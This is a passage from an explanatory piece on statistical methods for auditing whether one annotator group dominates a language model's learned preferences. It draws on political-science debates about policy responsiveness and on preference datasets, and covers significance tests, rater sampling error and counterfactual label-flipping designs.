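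Enns's paper finds that Gilens's restriction could have hidden real influence by the poor, but that correcting it doesn't show they had any. Strength In Numbers, a podcast on polling and politics, said the paradox had "obscured an underlying relationship of responsiveness to the poor", a stronger claim than the simulations support.

A second correction gives a similar answer. Enns discarded proposals until the levels of support matched in the two halves of the data, which gave 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. But he found that a powerless group appears to have influence under this method too. For middle-income people, the two corrections give quite different results, 0.25 (not statistically significant) with the indicator and 0.66 with matching. Putting both groups into a single regression doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the adjustment for survey error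 that Gilens and his earlier critics disagreed about.

The same problem arises with gender. Two recent articles had applied the gap restriction to men and women, and one found that policy moved against women's preferences, with a coefficient of −0.22. Adding the indicator changed the coefficient to 0.38. Enns did not treat 0.38 as proof of women's influence either, because men's and women's support had a correlation of 0.93 across the full data.

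He suggests analysing the public as a whole instead. The whole public's support for a policy strongly predicts its adoption, even when the regression includes the positions of business groups and mass-membership organizations. But this support has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent would probably produce much the same result.

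### Is the head start itself a form of influence?

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusion had really changed. If proposals pass more easily when the affluent favor them more, that sounds close to what most people thought Gilens meant.

Enns replied that a head start would be a different mechanism from responding to support, and that it might not benefit the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Most of the affluent opposed the cut, but it still belonged to the class of proposals that pass more often, because they supported it more than the poor did. Enns also thinks it implausible that politicians compare the two groups' support, because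 they don't have such detailed data.

The Medicare example shows that the head start sometimes works against what most affluent people want. The point about politicians' data is weaker, because a government could produce part of the head start by giving more weight to the affluent, without comparing anyone. In the invented table, a head start of 10 points accounts for the numbers if only the affluent matter, 20 points if both groups matter equally, and 30 points if only the poor matter. The less influence we attribute to the affluent, the larger the unexplained head start has to be.

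Enns's simulations have the same property. In the version where only the affluent had influence, he built in a head start of 1.18, but the regression for the poor estimated it at 1.69 because the indicator had absorbed some of the affluent's influence. His phrase "equal influence" therefore applies only to the two slopes, not to the source of the head start, and he calls the evidence on whether the head start benefits the affluent inconclusive.

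### From degrees of support to a choice between two responses

A prompt is contested only if the two groups' majorities prefer different responses, which is a stricter test of disagreement than a ten-point gap. If 85 percent of nurses and 60 percent of the other annotators prefer response A, the gap is 25 points, but the prompt is not contested because both majorities prefer A. On contested prompts, a model that follows the nurses and one that follows the others produce very different win rates. Enns's second finding, that a powerless group looks as influential as a powerful one, doesn't apply to this comparison.

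Enns's criticism would apply if the auditor used degrees of support. Reward models give graded scores, so an auditor might select prompts on which the nurses' support for a response differs from the others' by more than ten points, then check how well the nurses' support predicts the score. That would repeat Gilens's design and both of the errors Enns described.

A reader of Gelman's post illustrated a different limitation of the strict test with two policies. Thirty percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich support the first, and the figures are reversed for the second. If the government weighs both groups equally, it treats the two policies the same, because average support for each is 50 percent. Neither group's support then predicts the government's decision, so someone using Gilens's method would conclude that neither group had influence.

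In an audit, this means that the win rate on contested prompts measures only the difference between two parties' influence. Let $g$ be how much the probability of response A rises when G wants A instead of B, and let $m$ be the same for the majority of the others. If the two effects simply add up, and neither response has a head start, then

$$g - m = 2w - 1 \qquad g + m = 2f - 1$$

where $w$ is G's win rate on contested prompts and $f$ is the rate at which the model follows a shared choice. If $w$ is 50 percent and $f$ is 95 percent, G and the others each have an effect of 0.45. If $w$ and $f$ are both 50 percent, each has an effect of zero, because the model ignores everybody. The contested prompts look the same in both cases, and only the shared ones tell them apart. In the audit of 1,000 prompts described earlier, $w$ was 15 percent and $f$ was 95 percent, which gives $g = 0.10$ and $m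 = 0.80$. These figures measure influence only if nothing else connects the votes with the model's choices.

Simpson's paradox can also occur with a simple count of wins if the model already favors one kind of response. For example, it could occur if a model tends to choose the shorter reply and an auditor compares how often the nurses win on their contested prompts with how often the teachers win on theirs.

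| Group | Wins when it wants the shorter reply | Wins when it wants the longer reply | All contested prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Teachers | 40 of 50 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

The nurses win more often than the teachers on both kinds of prompt but much less often overall, because the nurses usually want the reply that the model tends to avoid. An auditor who ranked the groups by overall win rate would get the order wrong.

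### Disagreements that come from having too few raters

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows what each group prefers. In practice, a few members of each group label each prompt, and their majority may differ from the whole group's.

Suppose 60 percent of nurses prefer response A. If three nurses chosen at random label the prompt, B wins among them whenever at least two are from the other 40 percent. The probability is

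$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.352$$

So the sample shows the wrong majority 35 percent of the time. With eleven raters the figure is still 25 percent, and reducing it to 5 percent takes about 65 raters. Clear preferences are much easier to measure. If 80 percent of nurses prefer A, the majority of three raters is wrong about 10 percent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 1 percent.

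These mistakes make some prompts look contested when the two groups actually agree. If 60 percent of nurses and 60 percent of the other annotators prefer A, the prompt looks contested whenever exactly one of the two samples has a majority for B. That happens 46 percent of the time with three raters from each group and 37 percent with eleven.

In the audit of 1,000 prompts, suppose 100 of the 940 shared prompts are close calls of this kind, while the 60 real disputes are clear-cut. With eleven raters on each side, about 37 false disputes will join the 60 real ones. On a false dispute, the model usually chooses the response both groups prefer, so the nurses appear to win when the other group's sample is the one that misrepresents its group. That happens in about half the false disputes, whoever controls the model. If the nurses dictate with a 5 percent error rate, the false disputes lower their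 win rate from 95 percent to about 78, and if they have no influence, the false disputes raise it from 5 percent to about 22, so either result could be mistaken for partial influence.

Unequal sample sizes cause a different error. Suppose three nurses and 51 other annotators label each close call. The larger sample is rarely wrong, so most false disputes arise because the three nurses were unrepresentative. The model then goes against the nurses' recorded vote on about 87 percent of the false disputes, even if it always does what nurses as a whole want. Auditors find it hardest to recruit raters from small groups, and this error makes those groups look less influential than they are.

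An auditor can reduce these errors by using separate raters to select the prompts and to score them. One panel from each group decides which prompts look contested. A second panel from each group then labels those prompts without seeing the first panels' labels, and the auditor counts a win or a loss only where the second panels show the same disagreement. If the same labels served both purposes, an accidental majority would both put a prompt into the test and determine who won. With fresh raters, the accident would have to happen twice. Of the 100 close calls, about 37 look contested to the first panels of eleven, but both pairs of panels find the same false dispute on only about 7.

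This check discards some real disputes. If 80 percent of nurses want A and 80 percent of the others want B, two pairs of eleven-person panels will both detect the disagreement about 95 percent of the time. If each majority is only 60 percent, that falls to about 32 percent. The remaining prompts are therefore mostly those where each side has a clear majority. These are the most useful for testing dictatorship, but they provide little evidence about close votes, where a minority's ordinary influence would appear. The auditor should report how many prompts the second panel rejected.

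New raters also help if the audited prompts were in the training data. If a model has memorized three nurses' labels on a prompt, checking it against those labels measures memorization, and the match may disappear when the auditor uses labels from other nurses.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

The calculations above treat each rater as having a fixed preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption using two datasets in which people rated prompts or responses from 0 to 100, and sometimes rated very similar material twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, 20 percent of these repeated pairs differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was 36 percent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request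 for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

A larger panel would average these changes out if they were random, but in PluriHarms the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A second panel drawn from the same population would include the same kind of raters and repeat the error, so separating selection from scoring doesn't solve this.

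But the 18.6 percent isn't an error rate. The consistent raters may sincerely hold stricter views, and removing the others would then change whose opinions count as well as how reliable the data are. The figure also comes from ratings rather than choices between two responses. Someone whose ratings of both responses drift up by 20 points will still prefer the same one.

Unstable labels would create false disputes between nurses and other annotators mainly if one group were less consistent than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, which is reassuring for groups defined by those traits. The finding is less informative about occupations, or about groups that worked under different instructions or for different pay. An auditor can check by giving raters some pairs twice, with the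 order of the responses reversed, and comparing how often members of each group change their choices.

### When the group and the model share a taste

Even with perfect labels, the model may side with a group for reasons unrelated to the group's votes. Political scientists have suggested several such common causes for the head start in Gilens's data. Robert Erikson suggested that the proposals poorer people prefer may face a harder political environment, which could include organized interests, rules that favour the status quo and politicians' own opinions. The political theorist Terry Bouricius, in a comment on Enns's article, pointed out that nearly all members of Congress are in the top 10 percent of earners, so they may vote as the affluent would like because they are affluent themselves.

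In an audit, the shared preference could be for short answers. Suppose a developer penalizes long replies during training, so the model always chooses the shorter of two responses, and nurses prefer the shorter one on 54 of 60 contested prompts. Like the earlier model that always chose the cautious reply, this one gives them a win rate of 90 percent, even if none of them labelled anything.

Separate win rates for short and long replies would help, but the nurses want the longer reply on only 6 prompts, which is little evidence. A better test would include more of these prompts, along with pairs of equally long responses on which the groups still disagree. If the nurses win no more often than anyone else on the equal-length pairs, their success depended on length.

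That still doesn't settle whether the nurses had influence. The model may favour short replies because it learned to from the nurses' labels, and the results would again be 54 wins and 6 losses. In that case, adjusting for length removes the effect the audit was meant to find. Enns's indicator carries the same risk, since it can absorb influence that belongs to the affluent. Whether an adjustment is appropriate depends on where the preference for short replies came from, which the model's final choices don't reveal.

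Training records may help, because the code will contain any length penalty the developer applied. The auditor can also run the same contested prompts on the starting model, before any preference training. Pretraining on a large body of text may already have given that model a preference for the kind of answer nurses like, for example because much of the medical writing in the text is cautious. If the starting model sided with the nurses on 9 of the 60 prompts and the final model sides with them on 51, pretraining can't explain the change. The nurses' labels might explain it, but so might the instructions to annotators or a penalty that the developer added at the same stage.

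If the starting model already sided with the nurses on 50 prompts, preference training changed very little. The nurses' labels may have had no effect, or they may have stopped the other annotators' labels from shifting the model's choices, which would be real influence. Changing the nurses' labels and retraining would distinguish between these explanations.

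## How much can a few dozen contested prompts show?

If the groups disagree on 6 percent of prompts, an audit of 100 prompts contains about six that test which group prevails, though by chance it could easily contain three or ten. Even after taking precautions against false disputes, the auditor has to work out what so few cases can establish.

### The exact binomial test

Suppose group G wins all six contested prompts. The exact binomial test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the model chose between G and the majority of the others by a fair coin flip on each prompt. G would win all six with probability 1/64 and lose all six with the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. If G wins five of six, the calculation includes the six ways to win exactly five as well as the one way to win all six, and the p-value is 2 × 7/64 =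 0.22. With only five contested prompts, even winning all five gives a p-value of 0.06, so no result could pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

An auditor might instead compare the model's two overall agreement rates. In the audit of 1,000 prompts, the model agreed with G on 90.2 percent and with the majority of the others on 94.4 percent. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two yes-or-no measurements of the same items.

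| | Model matches the majority of the others | Model doesn't match it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model matches G** | 893 | 9 |
| **Model doesn't match G** | 51 | 47 |

Only the 9 and the 51 prompts can make the two rates differ. Statisticians call these discordant pairs, and with two responses per prompt they are the contested prompts. If the true rates were equal, each of the 60 would be equally likely to fall in either group, so the exact version of McNemar's test is the binomial test again. Here it gives a p-value of about 3 in 100 million. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the rates as coming from separate samples of 1,000 prompts would give about 4 in 10,000.

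A fair coin is rarely the hypothesis that an auditor cares about, however. The same 9 wins can be tested against others.

| Hypothesis | Expected wins in 60 | Chance of a result at least as far from it as 9 wins |
|---|---|---|
| G dictates, with 5% errors | 57 | effectively zero |
| The model sides with either equally often | 30 | 3 in 100 million |
| G has no influence, with 5% errors | 3 | 0.3% |

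Judging by the last row, G's six extra wins probably aren't luck. However, the earlier breakdown by margin showed that an ordinary vote on closely divided prompts would produce them too.

A confidence interval contains every win rate that the data don't rule out at a chosen confidence level. For 9 wins in 60, the 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 26 percent by Wilson's formula, a common approximation, and from 7 to 27 percent by the exact method. Both intervals exclude dictatorship but are consistent with quite different rules. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), for example, compares each group's success with its proportional share of the contested pairs. For a group with 20 percent of the labels, that share would be 20 percent of the pairs, which is inside both intervals.

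### When a group never wins

G won none of the 48 prompts on which more than 62.5 percent of the others opposed it. This doesn't show that its true win rate there is zero. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of no wins in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 48 prompts, the limit is about 6 percent.

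This is enough to reject the proportional rule, at least if that rule would also give G a fifth of the lopsided prompts, because the chance of G winning none of 48 would then be about 2 in 100,000. But it isn't enough to show that G never overrides a large majority, since G could do so on one lopsided prompt in 20 and still have a reasonable chance of winning none here. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the auditor would need about 300 lopsided prompts with no wins for G. Such prompts made up 4.8 percent of the audit, so the auditor would need more than 6,000 prompts in total.

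### Dictatorship is easier to reject than a slight tilt is to find

A few contested prompts can be enough to refute a claim of dictatorship, because the claim implies that G should win nearly all of them. If G dictates with a 5 percent error rate, it has a 0.7 percent chance of losing two or more of three contested prompts. If the model instead follows the majority with the same error rate, that chance is 99 percent. An audit of 50 prompts would contain about three contested prompts.

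That calculation depends on the error rate the auditor fixed in advance. If the claim allowed errors on 20 percent of contested prompts, a dictator would lose two or more of three about 10 percent of the time. Six contested prompts would still be enough, because a dictator would lose four or more of them less than 2 percent of the time. With so few cases, though, a couple of prompts that only look contested because there were too few raters could lead the auditor to clear a group that does dictate.

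Confirming dictatorship takes many more prompts. By the same bound, G would have to win 59 contested prompts in a row before the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that its win rate exceeds 95 percent. Winning 57 of 60 gives an interval of about 86 to 98 percent, which is consistent with dictatorship at an error rate of 5 percent but also at 10 percent. Confirming the claim separately for close and lopsided votes would take 59 straight wins on each.

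A slight tilt is the hardest thing to detect. The power of a test is its chance of finding an effect that is really there, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. For a true win rate $w$ tested against 50 percent at the 5 percent level, the number of contested prompts required is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The gap between $w$ and 50 percent is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number.

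| True win rate | Contested prompts for 80% power | Audited prompts if 6% are contested |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 30 | 500 |
| 60% | about 200 | 3,300 |
| 55% | about 800 | 13,000 |
| 53% | about 2,200 | 37,000 |

The rich won 53 percent of the 185 contested policies in Gilens's data. If that were their true win rate, a sample that size would have only about an 11 percent chance of producing a significant result.

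*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, raised its number of paired refusal tests from 30 to 50 because 30 could detect only flagrant one-sidedness. Even with 50, detecting a 3-to-1 asymmetry would require 60 percent of the pairs to be discordant, since it takes about 30 discordant pairs. If only 18 percent were discordant, there would be nine such pairs, and they would have to split about 91 percent to 9 percent to give 80 percent power. The protocol reserves formal tests for results pooled across subjects, and its software labels any slice with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". Under that rule, an auditor who split 60 contested prompts by topic would have to apply the label to nearly every topic.

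### Sixty prompts can carry the information of 27

All of these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the 60 contested prompts cover 12 topics, with five on each. If the model sides with G on one question about painkillers, it will probably do so on the next. The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in the sample. With $m$ prompts per topic and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes within a topic, it is

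$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 2.2, so the 60 prompts carry as much information as about 27 independent ones. The interval around G's 15 percent win rate widens from 8–26 percent to about 6–33 percent. The wider interval still excludes dictatorship, but it might no longer support a finding near the threshold.

Adding prompts on the same topics helps less and less. However many the auditor adds, 12 topics with this correlation cannot give more information than 12/0.3 = 40 independent prompts. Sixty prompts on 60 different topics would give more information than a thousand on these 12.

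The auditor usually doesn't know the correlation in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, correlation between paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions. An auditor can resample whole topics in the same way, drawing 12 at random from the 12, allowing repeats, keeping all the prompts on each topic drawn, and recalculating the win rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the win rates gives an interval that accounts for the correlation, although the interval is rough with only 12 topics.

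*A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small. If the same were true of this audit, 60 prompts would provide only as much information as 10 to 22 would.

If the auditor asks the model each question ten times, the answers show how consistently it chooses, but the audit still covers only 60 disputes. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

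### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests ten groups at the 5 percent level has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and no group has an unusual win rate. Holm's procedure, one of the corrections in *evalci*, keeps that chance at or below 5 percent. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. A group that wins all six of its contested prompts would fail the first comparison, because its p-value of 0.03 is larger than 0.005. A group with no losses would need at least nine wins to pass.

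*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studied language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, with 100 respondents in each comparison. Correcting for all 666 comparisons among 37 models raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after that correction would take about three times as many respondents.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, so it suits a first search for groups to examine more closely. Either correction must cover every group the auditor tested, including those left out of the final report.

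In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) avoid tests that assume independence, because ratings by the same person are related, and so are ratings of the same item. Instead, they shuffle the raters' demographic profiles, recalculate the result for the shuffled groups, and count how often it is as extreme as the real one. An auditor could similarly attach the label "nurse" to 20 random annotators thousands of times and count how often such a group wins as many disputes as the real nurses do. The comparison has to be made within the same range of margins, because a random group will oppose the majority mainly on close prompts, which are the easiest to win.

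### Datasets with many raters per item

A group's vote on a prompt requires several of its members to have judged that prompt, and most preference datasets don't provide this.

DICES, a collection of safety ratings, comes closest. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US raters judge the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, and kept the ratings of 104. Those 104 were 57 women and 47 men, with between 13 and 25 people from each of five racial or ethnic groups. Another 990 conversations have 60 to 70 ratings each.

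Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the groups "as if they were voting blocks". They took each group's most common rating of each of the 350 conversations and measured how well it agreed with the most common rating outside the group. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.80 between men and women, but individual men and women agreed with each other far less, at 0.175 on a similar scale. People can disagree a great deal without producing contested items, because two groups that are divided in the same way have the same majority.

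An auditor can use alpha to estimate the share of conversations on which the groups' votes differ. If "safe" verdicts outnumber "unsafe" ones by between two and three to one, two unrelated groups would disagree on 38 to 44 percent of conversations. An alpha of 0.80 means the groups disagree one fifth as often, on about 8 or 9 percent. So DICES probably contains about 30 conversations on which men and women voted differently, enough to detect a 3-to-1 advantage but not a much smaller one. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) lists a study by Movva and colleagues that found no clear demographic alignment in GPT-4's safety judgments on this dataset. With so few contested conversations, a moderate tilt towards one sex would be easy to miss.

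White raters agreed less with everyone else. Their alpha was 0.55, which implies disagreement on about 17 to 20 percent of conversations, or 60 to 70 of the 350. The 13 multiracial raters had a similar alpha of 0.59, but shuffled groups of the same size often scored about as low, so their low alpha may be due to the small panel. The result for the 25 white raters remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

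*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives a different impression of the same data. It fits simple rules to each group's votes and finds that the rules for white raters, women, Generation Z and the college-educated are relatively close to those for the overall majority. Each of these is the largest group in its category. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast may be partly because the overall majority includes the white raters' own votes, while Prabhakaran and colleagues left them out.

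The share of prompts that are contested also depends on which group is tested. Aroyo and colleagues report that safety experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34 percent of the 350 conversations, about 119 in all. That is plenty for a test, but in about 105 of them the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". A model that called everything unsafe would agree with the experts on 88 percent of the contested conversations without following either group's judgments.

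*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) sought out controversial, value-laden subjects, so its prompts are a promising source of disputes. But *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that each of the 1,500 participants wrote their own opening prompt and rated up to four responses to it. Because each prompt has only one annotator, other people would need to label the same responses before anyone could count how often group majorities differ.

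Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is larger. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. If 6 percent of those prompts divided two groups, about 155 would be contested, enough to detect a true win rate of about 61 percent. But ten annotators may include only five from each group, and with panels that small, many of the apparent disputes would be false.

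Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey with the opposite design. They showed 15,000 people 20 prompts each from a set of 60, which gave about 5,000 choices per prompt. Such a survey can measure each group's majority very accurately, but it can include at most 60 disputes.

### Choosing prompts to provoke disagreement

An auditor can also search for contested prompts instead of relying on random draws. *The End Justifies the Mean* offers a way to picture this search. Each group scores responses by weighting their features, and the weights define a direction. If the differences between two responses are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of contested pairs is the angle between the groups' directions divided by 180 degrees. A 6 percent rate of contest corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so the region where the groups disagree is narrow and randomly drawn pairs will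 rarely fall in it.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes how to search for such cases in vision research. To find out which of two neural networks better predicts how people recognize images, experimenters create images that the networks classify differently. A person's answer can't agree with both, so every answer counts against at least one network. An auditor could similarly train one program to predict G's votes and another to predict everyone else's, then search for prompts on which the predictions differ. The language model's choice on each of those prompts would then count against one of the two groups.

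A search for the largest predicted disagreements will also find the prompts where the programs make their largest errors, so some of these disagreements will disappear when real members of both groups vote.

A simpler approach is to use existing measures of disagreement. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) uses 498 survey questions that others had selected as highly contentious. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) samples texts evenly across levels of disagreement, measured by the spread of all the annotators' labels. But individual labels can be widely spread even when the groups' majorities agree, as they do for men and women in DICES.

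Zhang and colleagues vary the responses rather than the prompts. When they drew four responses independently from an ordinary language model, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked the model to write four responses representing diverse values, 60 percent did. An auditor could therefore use this method to produce disagreement over everyday questions. But the model may rarely write some of these responses unless asked for diverse values, so its choice between them may not affect what users see.

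### Stopping early

Labels from two panels are expensive, so an auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeating an ordinary test after each new batch raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the auditor runs the binomial test after six contested prompts and, if the result isn't significant, again after twelve. The chance of a false alarm is 3.1 percent for the first test alone and 3.9 percent for the second alone, but 5.9 percent for the two together, and it keeps rising with further tests.

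Sequential tests avoid this by setting the stopping rule in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation and stops when they pass a fixed limit. With 5 percent errors, each contested prompt changes the odds between dictatorship and no influence by the factor of 19 calculated earlier, so a lead of two changes them by a factor of 361. Stopping at the first lead of two gives the wrong answer about 0.3 percent of the time and takes an average of 2.2 contested prompts.

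The auditor should use lopsided prompts for this, since a group without special power can win close ones. But the test can still only choose between two hypotheses, that G is a dictator or that G is powerless. If the model's answers actually match G's preference half the time, the test still stops, after four prompts on average, and is equally likely to end in either result.

### What selected prompts no longer measure

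Prompts chosen to divide people don't represent ordinary use, and neither do the conversations in DICES, whose human participants were trying to provoke the chatbot. A claim of dictatorship covers every prompt within its stated range, so the supposed dictator's repeated losses on selected prompts count against the claim as much as losses on typical ones. But a group's win rate on selected prompts can be a poor guide to how often it gets its way in practice.

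Suppose an auditor collects 300 contested prompts, of which 240 are close and 60 lopsided. As in the original audit, G wins 75 percent of the close ones and none of the lopsided ones, so it wins 180 of the 300, or 60 percent. In ordinary use, only 20 percent of contested prompts were close, so G's win rate there would be 0.2 × 75 = 15 percent. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how the auditor selected the prompts.

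If the auditor knows how likely each kind of prompt was to enter the sample, weighting the results in this way recovers the ordinary rate. The larger sample also measures G's success on close votes much more precisely than the original 12 prompts did. But a prompt the auditor invented could not have appeared in a sample of ordinary use, so it has no correct weight. The auditor still needs a random sample of real prompts to find out how often such disputes occur.

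## What does changing the labels and retraining reveal that observation cannot?

An auditor who can only observe a finished model is limited to the disagreements that annotators happened to have. An auditor who has the training labels and can retrain the model can create new disagreements. A counterfactual test changes one group's labels, leaves everyone else's alone, retrains the model and compares its choices with those of the original. The group's counterfactual influence is the share of choices that change on prompts kept out of training. The test applies the idea of decisiveness to training, since it holds all the other votes fixed.

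The test also gives the auditor more contested prompts. In the audit of 1,000 prompts, group G and the majority of the others wanted the same response on 940. If the auditor reverses all of G's labels, so that each rejected response becomes the chosen one, G's labels oppose the majority's on those 940 prompts and match them on the other 60. By the earlier power calculation, 940 disputes are enough to detect a win rate of 55 percent. Without the reversal, detecting it would take an audit of about 13,000 prompts. However, all 940 results come from the same retrained model, so the auditor needs to repeat the training several times.

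### A design with four arms

A full test compares four versions of the training data, or arms, and trains several models on each:

- **Original labels.** Nothing changes except the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.
- **G flipped.** The auditor reverses G's labels and keeps everyone else's.
- **Others flipped.** The auditor reverses everyone else's labels and keeps G's.
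- **Random set flipped.** The auditor reverses the labels of randomly chosen annotators outside G, who together supplied as many labels as G did.

To work out what to expect from each arm, suppose the model chooses on each held-out prompt as if it had counted the annotators' votes. G supplies 20 percent of the labels, so when united it can decide any prompt on which the others' majority is below 62.5 percent. Suppose G is united on 100 such prompts among the 940 shared ones. As before, G won 9 of the 60 contested prompts. The table shows how many of the 1,000 original choices would change, ignoring errors.

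| Arm | G dictates | G has ordinary weight | G has no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, new seed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G flipped | 1,000 | 109 | 0 |
| Others flipped | 0 | 891 | 1,000 |
| Random set flipped | 0 | few | few |

When G has ordinary weight, flipping its labels and retraining changes the model's choices on the 100 close shared prompts and the 9 disputes that G had won. G agreed with the model about 95 percent of the time before the flip, but it controls about 11 percent of the choices.

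Flipping the others produces the exact reverse of the data with G flipped, so a model that depended only on labels would make opposite choices in the two arms on every prompt. Comparing the arms can therefore reveal choices that don't depend on labels. If the model picks the shorter reply in both arms, the cause is probably a length penalty or something the model learned before preference training. Observation alone couldn't separate these causes from the influence of the labels when both the nurses and the model preferred short replies.

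Real training runs also differ by chance. If two runs on the original labels disagree on a share $r$ of prompts, and flipping G's labels really changes a share $c$, the auditor will see a share of about

$$c(1 - 2r) + r$$

provided chance affects all prompts equally. With $r$ at 5 percent, G's true influence of 10.9 percent would appear as 14.8 percent, and a group with no influence would appear to have 5 percent.

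In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped varying shares of the labels in a public preference dataset at random, without targeting any group, and trained reward models on the result, using five seeds for a small model and three for a larger one. Swapping 10 percent of the labels flipped 11 percent of the small model's preferences, and swapping half flipped 44 percent. So if nurses supplied 10 percent of the labels and flipping them changed 11 percent of the choices, the auditor would have no evidence that nurses' labels had more influence than others.

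Wu's results also show why the auditor should count changed choices rather than compare accuracy. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. If both figures cover the same test pairs, about 6 percent of the choices went from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out.

### Does the group have more power than its numbers give it?

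If flipping G's labels changes more of the model's choices than flipping the labels of a random set of the same size, G has more power than its numbers alone would give it. But the extra power may come only from G's members voting together.

Suppose 20 nurses and 45 of the other 80 annotators prefer response A to response B, so A wins 65 to 35. Flipping the nurses' votes makes B the winner by 55 to 45. A random 20 of the other annotators would split about 11 to 9 in favour of A, and flipping their votes would leave A ahead by 63 to 37. The nurses are therefore decisive as a group, even though every vote counts equally.

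The auditor can test whether the nurses' influence comes from their unity or from extra weight by recounting the votes after each flip, with every label weighted equally, and comparing the recount with the retrained model. If the recount predicts 109 changes and the model makes 110, the nurses' unity explains their influence. If the model makes 400, something is giving their labels extra influence, perhaps weights in the training code or the way their labels on some prompts generalize to others. The auditor could also flip the labels of an equally united group, such as the teachers, for comparison.

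The random set should also have labelled similar prompts. When Wu swapped the labels on the most closely matched 30 percent of pairs, 40 percent of the small model's preferences flipped, compared with 23 percent for the most clear-cut pairs. A group that labels mostly closely matched pairs could therefore seem more powerful than a random set that labelled clear-cut ones.

### Flipping, removing and reweighting

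Removing G's labels leaves only labels that somebody actually gave, so it seems more natural than reversing them, but the test again depends on the few contested prompts. On prompts where the others agree with G, their labels still favor what G wanted.

| Change to G's labels | G dictates | G has ordinary weight | G has no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip them | 1,000 | 109 | 0 |
| Remove them | 60 | 9 | 0 |

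Even if G dictated every choice, removing its labels would change the model's choices on only the 60 contested prompts, assuming the model then followed the majority of the others. An auditor who saw 94 percent of the choices stay the same could easily conclude that G had little influence.

Removing the nurses' labels shows what users would have seen if the developer had never recruited the nurses. Removal also shrinks the dataset, so the random arm should lose the same number of labels. Tuning a model on one group's labels alone is the extreme case, in which every other group's labels are removed. It shows what the group wants but not how much its labels influence the model when pooled with others.

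Reweighting keeps all the real labels but makes G's count for more or less. An auditor can train with G's labels at half, normal and double weight to find the weight at which particular choices change. But small adjustments usually change few choices, and if the model already does exactly what G wants, giving G more weight changes nothing.

Some training methods reweight annotators automatically. The one in *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability during training and gives less weight to labels that appear unreliable. On MultiPref, whose training portion has 227 annotators, it rated most as highly reliable but gave a sizeable minority less weight. A group concentrated in that minority would have less power than its label count suggests, even though nobody decided to discount it. Such a method also complicates the flipping test. It might rate the nurses as unreliable because their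 flipped labels now contradict everyone else's, which would make their influence look weaker than it was.

### When several groups want the same thing

Suppose nurses, teachers and lawyers have equal weight and all prefer response A. Flipping any one group's labels leaves A ahead by two votes to one, so no single group has any counterfactual influence on this prompt. Yet A won because of their labels. Philosophers call this outcome overdetermined, because any two of the groups would have been enough to produce it.

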